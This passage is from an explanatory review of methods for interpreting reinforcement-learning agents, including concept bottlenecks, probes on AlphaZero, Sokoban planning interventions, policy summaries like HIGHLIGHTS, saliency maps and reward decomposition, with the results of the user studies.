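Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the pixel networks. The scores broadly support this, except for the guided agent in Boxing, but the setup gave SCoBots advantages. Their object extractor read positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, while the networks had to learn to recognise objects from pixels. In Skiing and Kangaroo, the guided agents also received extra rewards that the networks did not. The networks were also fairly weak in some games. In Kangaroo, for example, the same kind of network scored 13,297 on an older version of the environments without random repetition of actions.

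The choice of concepts affects the tree more than the network. Removing the relations lowered the tree-based agents' scores in six games, but the neural version's in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, whereas a tree that tests one value at a time needs the distance as an input.

In Pong, the player has to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The tree showed that the unguided SCoBot largely ignored the ball and chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with the opponent's. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are closely correlated (0.996). When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play.

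The pixel network's score also fell in the changed version of the game, although maps of the important parts of its input had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that it was playing for the right reasons. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects, and agents trained on the shorter list could play both versions. Similarly, a corridor robot that had never received the colour of the light could not have learned to act differently under red.

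The bottleneck ensures that the policy uses only what is on the list, and the tree covers every state the list can describe. This makes a SCoBot a global explanation, unlike a readable state or reward alone. But a large tree is still hard to read as a whole, and the paper's examples each show the path through the tree for a single screen. The researchers found the flaw in such a path and confirmed it by changing the game. The list can also omit things that matter. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent would need a concept of the maze as well as of the objects in it.

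### Reading concepts out of a trained network

Developers who already have a trained network can look for concepts in its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a list of activations g and calculates a score for each possible value k of a concept:

score for k = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Each value k has its own weights w, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score. Researchers record the network's activations in many states where they know the correct value, then fit the weights to these examples without changing the network.

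A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the policy uses it. For example, if a neural network controlled the corridor robot, a probe might easily distinguish green light from blue, although the robot behaves identically under both. A probe can also succeed because of a correlation. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are so closely correlated that a probe would predict the ball's height almost perfectly from a network that tracked only that paddle. A powerful probe may also compute the concept itself rather than read it from the activations, so researchers usually train a second probe on the raw input for comparison.

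In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess by playing only against itself. They took human concepts from conventional chess programs, ranging from whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to an overall evaluation of the position. They probed for each concept at every block of the network and at many points in training.

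The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, which suggests that the network computes something related to them, but the predictions were usually incomplete. McGrath and colleagues also used sets of concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. Early in training, this evaluation depended mostly on the value of the pieces on the board. King safety and piece mobility became important much later. A second training run developed in a very similar way.

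These results give a general picture of how AlphaZero evaluates positions, but not of how it chooses moves. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining the network with a search through possible continuations, and the probes don't cover the search. McGrath and colleagues also say that probing measures correlation, not causation.

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people may not. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, and represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Since these concepts have no names, the researchers presented them as chess puzzles.

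Four of the world's top grandmasters got better at solving chess puzzles after studying example positions along with parts of AlphaZero's search. This shows that experts can learn from a network's internal representation without a verbal description, though four players are too few to establish how reliably they can do so. The method used only one concept to explain each plan, so it transfers parts of AlphaZero's knowledge rather than its whole policy.

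### Testing whether the agent uses a concept

To test whether a concept affects behaviour, researchers intervene on the agent's activations so that they represent a different value of the concept, then check whether the agent acts accordingly. If adding the direction for "has the key" made a corridor robot without the key turn right, this would show that its policy depends on that direction. Changing the represented colour from green to blue would have no effect if the policy ignored colour, even if a probe could tell the two colours apart.

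In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a model for predicting the results of its actions. Its recurrent network has three layers and updates them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

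Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent represents two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The correct answers come from the rest of the run, so the probes have to predict the agent's future behaviour. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than one given the raw input for that square.

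When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes change when the first route is blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, which is what we would expect if the agent was improving a plan.

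The researchers designed levels for the interventions with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to redirect the agent and 200 to redirect a box, and repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

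| Layer changed | Agent redirected, probe weights | Agent redirected, random weights | Box redirected, probe weights | Box redirected, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. Their success rate varied between sets of weights, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The probe weights still did much better in most cases. The weakest result is for boxes in the first layer, where the probe weights succeeded 56% of the time and random weights 32%. These results are strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on these representations, which the AlphaZero probes could not establish.

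The arrows on a board show the agent's plan for one level, so they are a local explanation, though they cover the whole run instead of a single move. The global finding is that the agent solves levels by building and revising routes, but this doesn't let a reader predict which route it will prefer or which levels it will fail. The method also depended on a good guess about the agent's concepts and on a network that keeps separate numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a similar agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

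## Which moments of an agent's behaviour should a person be shown?

People watching an agent don't need names for its states or concepts, because they can see its behaviour directly. But few will watch for more than a few minutes, and an agent can produce any amount of footage, most of it routine. A policy summary is therefore a small selection. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines it as k trajectories, each with l consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. Users could instead ask to see the agent in situations they choose, but *Summarizing Agent Strategies* argues that a ready-made summary saves them the effort of specifying many queries. To choose well, they would also have to know which situations are worth asking about, which is often what they are trying to find out.

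### Moments when a mistake would be costly

HIGHLIGHTS, the usual starting point for later work, selects the moments when a wrong action would cost the agent most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to make people familiar with an agent's capabilities and limitations. They score each state by its importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over the actions available in s, so importance is the difference in expected return between the best action and the worst. Saulières traces the idea to work by Clouse in 1996. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in a test of written summaries, sets out the algorithm:

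1. Run the agent and calculate I(s) at every step.
2. While the summary has room, add the state.
3. Once the summary is full, compare I(s) with the least important state in it. If I(s) is higher, the new state replaces that one.
4. Store the steps just before and after each chosen state with it, so that the viewer sees a short clip.

The algorithm chooses while the agent is running, so nobody has to store all the footage.

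Amir and Amir tested the summaries on people. According to Sequeira and Gervasio's *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, participants watched highlights of three Pac-Man agents, each with more training than the last, and judged their relative performance better from these clips than from baseline summaries. This test is fairly undemanding, because a viewer can tell a good player from a poor one without understanding either one's strategy.

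The corridor robot shows which states the importance score favours. Suppose it starts at position 3 without the key, under a green light, and the summary has room for five states. The table lists the nine states of the run and which of them end up in the summary. The last column is for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant explained below.

| Move | Position | Key | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
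|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no | 0.082 | | kept |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0.091 | | kept |
| 3 | 1 | no | 0.101 | | kept |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 0.059 | | kept |
| 5 | 2 | yes | 0.125 | kept | |
| 6 | 3 | yes | 0.139 | kept | |
| 7 | 4 | yes | 0.154 | kept | |
| 8 | 5 | yes | 0.171 | kept | |
| 9 | 6 | yes | 0.190 | kept | kept |

At position 6 with the key, moving right opens the door and is worth 1. Moving left is worth 0.81, because the robot wastes one move going the wrong way and another coming back, and each wasted move multiplies the return by 0.9. Almost everywhere in the corridor, a wrong turn wastes two moves, so the importance of a state is 19% of its value. The exception in this run is position 1 with the key, where moving left has no effect and wastes only one move. A wrong turn therefore loses as much time during the search for the key as on the way to the door. Importance is lower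 during the search only because the reward is further off.

All five chosen states come after the robot has taken the key, so the summary leaves out the search. Adding two steps of context on either side of each state would help a little, because the clip around position 2 would begin with the robot picking up the key. But the viewer still wouldn't see the robot walk away from the door to reach the key, and the five clips would overlap so much that they amount to one.

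Recording more runs makes this worse. Position 6 with the key is a separate state under each colour of light, and all four non-red versions have an importance of 0.19. Even if the algorithm never stores the same state twice, four of the five clips would show the robot opening the door, each under a different colour of light, and the fifth would start one step earlier.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, from the same paper, deals with this redundancy by comparing each new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one. Suppose similarity depends first on whether the agent has the key and then on its position. The first five states of the run fill the summary. Position 3 with the key is most similar to position 2 with the key, so it replaces that state. Position 4 then replaces position 3, and so on up to position 6. The three states from the search stay in the summary because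 nothing similar to them has a higher score. The summary now gives a much better account of the strategy because it includes the search, the key and the door.

The improvement depends on the similarity measure, which someone has to design. If that measure gave a lot of weight to the colour of the light, the summary could include the same scene twice, with the light a different colour each time.

Neither version, nor any other method that selects from these recordings, would show that the robot gets stuck under a red light, because that state doesn't occur in them. Adding runs with a red light may not be enough. At position 4 with the key, the true Q-values are 0.81 for moving right and 0 for waiting, so an algorithm that used them would give the state an importance of 0.81 and put it at the top of the summary. But HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values. If those values are mistakenly equal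 for waiting and moving right, the importance is 0.154, the same as under green, and five states near the door still rank higher.

### Critical states

The difference between the best and worst actions can be large even when the choice is easy. For example, a driver on a straight road could always steer into the barrier. Other researchers therefore look for critical states, which Saulières loosely describes as states that significantly affect the agent's behaviour. He finds eight works on critical states, and their definitions vary.

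Sandy Huang and colleagues (2018) define a state as critical if one action has a much higher value than the others. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a study by Huang's team in which people saw the critical states of two policies for the video game Pong, one trained for much longer than the other. The researchers then asked participants whether they trusted each policy and whether they would take control from it in a series of new states. Seeing the critical states gave people a level of trust that suited the agents' performance. The question about taking control makes this a more practical test than ranking agents, because an agent's supervisor has to decide when to step in.

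Huber and colleagues similarly changed HIGHLIGHTS to subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. For the corridor robot, the second-best action is to wait, which delays it by one move, so every state scores 10% of its value. The five highest-scoring states are the same as before. Under the red light, if waiting has the same Q-value as moving right, the state where the robot gets stuck scores 0 and would be shown last.

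### Common, rare, confident and hesitant moments

Sequeira and Gervasio doubted that one measure could reveal both the strengths and the weaknesses of an agent. They propose several "interestingness elements", which they calculate from the agent's Q-values and from counts of what it did:

- **Frequency:** the states that the agent visited most often and least often.
- **Certainty:** the states in which it nearly always took the same action, and those in which its actions varied. The measure is action entropy, which CAPS also uses, scaled here to run from 0 to 1: −Σ p ln p / ln N, where p is the share of visits on which the agent took each action and N is the number of actions.
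- **Value:** local maxima, where the state's value is at least as high as that of any state that followed it, and local minima, where it is at least as low.
- **Sequences:** likely routes from a local minimum to a local maximum.

In the corridor, with enough exploration in the records, position 6 without the key is a local minimum, since every move from there leads to a state that is at least as good. Position 6 with the key is a local maximum. The route between them is the robot's whole errand, which HIGHLIGHTS missed. Frequency could also expose the fault, but only if someone recorded a red run. In a red run of 100 steps, the robot would spend more than 90 waiting at position 4, so this would be its most common state, whatever value it assigned to waiting.

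To find out what each element conveys, Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent had well-tuned settings. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from much further away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of time. The "fear-water" agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others, and never learned to cross. The table shows their results in 2,000 test games, with three lives per game.

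| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, each showing the three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. The participants weren't told that the players were machines. They said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice, and rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

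Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with the agents' actual performance using a divergence score that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The first two columns below cover how the three agents compare with one another, and the third covers where the high-vision agent needed practice.

| Clips in the summary | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help | Where the high-vision agent needs practice |
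|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
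| One long sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. The ratings alone do not fully support this, because people who saw clips of confident moments compared the agents about as well as those who saw the mixed summaries. But they got a poor idea from those clips of where the high-vision agent needed practice. Summaries that combined common and rare moments did well in all three columns. The single sequence, one clip of at most 80 steps, also did well on the ratings.

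The most varied summary, with one clip of each kind, was among the worst for comparing the agents and left people the least confident in their answers, even though it had six clips instead of four. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused viewers. Half its clips showed rare or hesitant moments, which may also have made the agents look worse than they were.

No summary gave people an accurate picture of where the fear-water agent needed practice, with divergences from 0.44 to 0.80. Sequeira and Gervasio think its behaviour was too monotonous for the elements to pick out different moments. Their measure may also have contributed, because it treated the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and a viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have been counted as wrong.

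### Moments when two agents disagree

People often want to choose between agents, but summarising each one separately can be unhelpful. The same states may be important for two good agents, and both may act identically in them, even if they act differently in much of the rest of the game. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) instead selects the states where the agents' actions differ.

The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm lets one agent lead and, at every step, compares its action with the one the other agent would take. When the actions differ, the second agent plays on alone for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm records where it gets to, then puts it back with the leader until the next disagreement. After a set number of games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

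Many disagreements don't matter, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right and both end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by where the two paths lead:

importance = |V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other agent)|

Here V(s) is the sum of both agents' values for the state, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A disagreement scores highly if both agents assign a high value to one outcome and a low value to the other. The summary excludes clips that begin or end in the same state or overlap too much.

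If the corridor robot were compared with a twin without the fault, the two would never disagree under a green light, and the summary would be empty. A single run under red would reveal the state where they differ, even if the faulty robot's Q-values were wrong, because the algorithm finds disagreements by comparing actions and uses values only to rank them. But the method needs a second agent, and it would miss any fault the two shared.

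Amitai and Amir first tested whether people could identify the better of two Frogger agents. They had already checked that HIGHLIGHTS helps people compare agents of very different skill, so they used three decent agents, with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some of the 74 participants saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, in the version that subtracts the second-highest Q-value. The others saw disagreement summaries, which showed both agents on the screen at once. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs.

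Some of this gap comes from one unlucky clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the best agent. The frog hopped back and forth between logs, and viewers took this for indecision. With five clips per summary, one odd clip can change people's view of an agent. Besides seeing different moments, only one of the groups saw both agents in the same situation, so the study supports the method as a whole rather than its selection rule alone. The ranking of the two weaker agents is also uncertain, because their averages come from only ten games each.

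A second study with 45 people was less conclusive. The agents drove on a motorway with different priorities, such as keeping their distance or driving fast in the right-hand lane, and participants judged which agent had more of a given trait. Participants did significantly better with disagreement summaries for one pair of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. For the other pair, they did somewhat worse with disagreement summaries on one question because the clips showed an agent speeding along an empty lane. Most participants found the two kinds of summary equally helpful.

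### Choosing examples for a learner

The methods so far measure something about the agent and assume that the resulting clips will inform the viewer. Machine teaching starts from the viewer. Researchers choose a model of how people learn from examples, then look for the examples from which that model would learn most. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

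maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over all sets T of k examples

where π* is the agent's policy, M is the assumed learner, π̂(T, M) is the policy that this learner would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

One such learner uses inverse reinforcement learning. It works out what reward the agent must be pursuing, then plans for itself what an agent with that reward would do. Researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features and look for the weights w. If the agent takes action a in state s when it could have taken a′, the weights must satisfy

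w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) counts how often the agent will meet each feature after taking action a, with later occurrences discounted. The condition means that the chosen action must be worth at least as much as the alternative.

Suppose a viewer knows how the corridor works and thinks the robot might receive a reward w₁ for picking up the key and w₂ for opening the door. If the viewer sees the robot move right with the key, they can infer that w₂ ≥ 0. Every other state with the key gives the same condition, so the viewer would learn nothing new from four of the five states that HIGHLIGHTS chose. If they see the robot move left without the key, they can infer that w₁ + 0.53w₂ ≥ 0, because the door opens six moves after the robot takes the key and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. Every other state without the key gives this same condition, so one example with the key and one without are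 enough. Lage and colleagues automate this reasoning with an algorithm that adds examples until their conditions cover all those that the policy implies.

This learner assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently, so it would wrongly expect the robot to walk to the door even when the light is red. No choice of weights makes waiting the best action at position 4 if the door has any positive value.

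The other learner that Lage and colleagues consider uses imitation learning. It predicts that the agent will do what it did in the most similar example, and it has no representation of a goal. Their algorithm chooses examples for this learner by repeatedly adding the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the remaining states. An imitator could learn about the red light from an example, but the selection method does little to favour one. Because the method counts errors, in a larger task a dangerous fault in a few states would affect the selection less than a harmless misunderstanding in many.

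### When the assumed learner is wrong

Lage and colleagues tested how well examples chosen for one kind of learner work for another. They used three tasks, which were a small Pac-Man game, a 9 by 9 grid whose tiles carry different rewards, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent sees six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give. Simulated learners generally reconstructed the policy best from examples chosen for their own kind, and in the two exceptions other examples worked about as well. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* reports that the effect of a mismatch depends on the task. No selection method was robust to a different learner in the grid, while some were more robust than others in Pac-Man and the HIV task.

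The researchers then showed 147 people one summary each and asked them to predict the agent's action in nine new states. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Task | Examples chosen for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
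| Grid | reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the grid. The simulated figures probably overstate how much a mismatch reduces accuracy, because Lage and colleagues picked summaries and test states that preserved the pattern from their simulations. In the HIV task, the imitator given the examples meant for the other learner was right 76% of the time over all unseen states, compared with 33% on the nine test states.

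In the HIV task, 78% of participants explained their predictions in a way that suggested imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test. Only one person described reasoning about a goal. As the theory predicts, people did better with the examples chosen for imitators. But the two summaries also differed in format. One had 12 separate states and the other had four sequences of three, which may have made it harder to find a match.

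In the grid, the choice of examples made no difference to how accurately people predicted the agent's behaviour. Participants who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and most participants' descriptions were too vague to classify. People who had understood the agent would also find it easier to describe its goal, so the reasoning may not have caused the better predictions. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only the colour of the tiles mattered. The two simulated learners could not make this mistake because the researchers had given them the right features.

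### Starting from what the viewer already believes

Another method chooses examples that correct the viewer's current beliefs. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They object that neither HIGHLIGHTS nor critical states take these beliefs into account. Earlier Bayesian methods did, but they could consider only a fixed list of possible rewards or policies, and longer lists needed more computation.

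Choudhury and colleagues represent the viewer's belief as a probability distribution over all possible rewards. They assume that the viewer expects the agent to prefer actions with higher Q-values without always choosing the best one. Each possible example then receives a score:

score = P(a | s, true reward) ÷ average of P(a | s, R) over rewards R drawn from the viewer's belief

The score is high if the agent's action makes sense given its real reward but would surprise the viewer. Suppose the viewer thinks the corridor robot's goal is equally likely to be opening the door or just reaching the right-hand end. With the key, the robot would go right with a probability of, say, 0.9 under either goal, so this example scores 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. Without the key, it would go left with a probability of 0.9 if its goal is to open the door and 0.1 if its goal is to reach the end. The average is 0.5, so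 this example scores 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and the method selects the search for the key over the walk to the right. The algorithm plans a sequence of examples with a high total score instead of picking them one at a time.

Choudhury and colleagues say their method gives a simulated viewer a more accurate belief about the reward than baseline methods do. They illustrate it on a small grid with three goals and have not yet tested it on people. A real viewer's beliefs are harder to find out than a simulated viewer's, and an example chosen to correct a belief the viewer doesn't hold could waste a place in the summary.

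### Showing what the agent would not do

All these methods show the agent's real behaviour. Mathematics teachers sometimes also show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to correct it. Narayan (2025) tried the same with robot policies in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. For the corridor robot, such an example might show it heading for the door without the key.

Participants learned about two robots on small grids. One delivered a package and had to avoid mud, while the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, then took practice tests with feedback. In the tests, a control group predicted the robot's path, a second group also explained their prediction, and a third group saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan based the wrong paths on common mistakes in an earlier study, so that they would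 target real misunderstandings.

The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The 39 participants predicted the robots' paths about equally well in all three groups (p = 0.53 for the number of correct answers). Thirty of them took another test a day or so later. On average, the control group did slightly worse than before and the other two slightly better, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Narayan nevertheless writes in the abstract that the findings suggest better retention. If there is an effect, it may come from explaining rather than from seeing errors, since the group that only explained its predictions had the largest drop in serious mistakes, though only eight people from that group returned for the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

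The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who had to give them, 15 mostly reasoned about the robot's rewards and penalties and two mostly imitated earlier examples, the reverse of what Lage and colleagues found in the HIV task. Those who reasoned about rewards and penalties also tended to predict the robot's behaviour better. The studies may have differed because of their material. Narayan's demonstrations introduced one trade-off at a time, such as whether a detour carries a larger penalty than crossing the mud, and the tasks involved finding a route to a visible goal. Participants in the HIV study had bar charts of six disguised biomarkers and no obvious way to tell what the agent was trying to achieve.

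## Do demonstrations work better with saliency maps, reward breakdowns or text?

A clip shows what an agent did but leaves the viewer to infer why. Someone who sees the corridor robot walk away from the door could think it is fetching a key or is lost. Researchers have therefore added heat maps of what influenced the agent or charts of the rewards it expected, and some have replaced the clips with written summaries. The charts have helped people most so far, though the design of the main study on them favoured them.

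### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the agent's input in which the brightest areas had the most influence on its action. Many methods produce one by blurring or covering a small part of the image, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes.

Huber and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't alter the image. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing the value among the units that contributed to it. In the basic version, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a share of 10 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. In Pacman, this highlighted nearly every object on the screen, so Huber and colleagues changed the rule in most of the image-processing layers to give the whole share to the input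 with the largest contribution. The new maps mostly highlighted the area around Pacman.

They tested these maps on 133 people recruited online, who saw five clips of each of three Pacman agents. One agent had trained on the ordinary score, one received rewards only for power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Half the participants saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other half saw random clips. In each half, some people also saw the maps, overlaid in green on the video.

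Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They then chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf, and received a bonus if they chose the better player.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for picking objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
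| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better clips raised every score, and three of the four increases were significant. Adding saliency maps didn't significantly improve any score. The improvement closest to significance was in choosing between agents, among people who saw random clips (p = 0.062). But people who saw random clips with maps scored only half as well at picking objects as those who saw random clips without them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps improved scores, which gave p = 0.965 for this comparison. Testing whether the maps lowered scores would have given about 0.035.

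The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored 2.13 on average with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Most of this gain came from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. That answer earned a point for all three agents, but the maps also highlight that area, so the gain may only show that people could read the maps. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true record of an agent's reasoning to score the descriptions against.

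Most participants seem to have made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations for picking objects mentioned the green areas, and some people found the maps hard to follow on video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent with highlights all over the screen was good because it took more into account, although it had not yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI chose between agents more accurately when they had maps, but each group had only four or five such participants.

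The maps are also poor at showing why the agent chose one action over another, because they don't adequately reflect the network's final layers, which calculate the value of each action. Huber and colleagues found this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer.

### Why a bright area is not a reason

Even a reader who understands saliency maps can draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. One saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seems to support the claim. The researchers then mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side. The area around it did not light up in the same way, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The agent may well have been responding to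 something near the original tunnel, but the map was not evidence of a general strategy of aiming at tunnels.

Few researchers make this kind of check. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Forty proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

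Methods that blur or cover pixels can also create images that the game could never produce. The network has not learned what to do with such images, so its response may not show how it uses the same pixels in normal play. For example, if we covered the light in the corridor to test whether it matters, the robot would face a light with no colour, which isn't in any of the 60 rows of its policy. Changing the light from red to green instead gives the robot a state that does occur. At position 4 with the key, this change would make the robot move right instead of waiting, which shows that the colour matters there.

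Atrey and colleagues recommend this second kind of test. Researchers first make a falsifiable claim about which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to recognise and what behaviour results. They then change the state of the game itself and see whether the pattern holds. Huber and colleagues' method doesn't create impossible images, but anyone reading its maps still has to guess what the agent is doing with the highlighted area.

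### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into named parts. Designers write the reward as a sum of components, such as one for driving fast and one for keeping to the right-hand lane, and the network learns a separate Q-value for each component:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent takes the action with the highest total. A bar chart of the parts shows what the agent expects to gain from an action, using the same numbers that determine its choice. But developers have to train the agent this way, so they can't add the charts to one that is already trained.

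For example, suppose the corridor robot also loses 0.02 for every move, while waiting costs nothing. At position 4, with the key and a red light, it might have these estimates:

| Action | Opening the door | Cost of moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0.81 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| Wait | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The robot waits because it wrongly expects to open the door just as soon by staying where it is as by moving. A clip of the robot standing still could not show this. A reader has to compare the expected rewards of both actions to understand the choice, because the door accounts for nearly all of the reward but is worth the same in each, so the small penalty for moving decides between them. A chart of the chosen action alone would wrongly suggest that the door was the whole reason.

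Septon, Huber and colleagues tested such charts in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. After screening, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pacman agents. As in the saliency study, participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS or random selections, here with or without the charts. For each pair of rewards, they said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. One driving agent, for instance, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane.

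People with charts gave significantly more correct answers than people without them, whichever clips they saw, in both driving (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and Pacman (p < 0.001). Without charts, HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random ones only in Pacman (p = 0.002). With charts, the choice of clips made no significant difference overall, but it may have helped with the hardest questions. The table gives the share of correct answers to two of those questions.

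| What participants saw | Driver: speed or changing lanes? | Pacman: ghosts or normal pills? |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Charts for random states | 44% | 20% |
| Charts for HIGHLIGHTS states | 55% | 31% |

Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. The charts therefore helped people with the driving question, but no group did better than guessing on the Pacman question.

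### Why charts helped when maps did not

Septon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The charts show the agent's preferences directly, whereas people have to work out what a highlighted area in a saliency map means for the agent's decisions. The agent also uses the values in the charts to choose its actions, while a saliency map made afterwards may not reflect the policy accurately. Finally, the charts came with still images, which are easier to study than video.

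The still images are also a weakness of the study, because only the groups with charts saw them, while the other groups watched clips. We therefore can't tell how much of the benefit came from the charts and how much from having time to study one scene.

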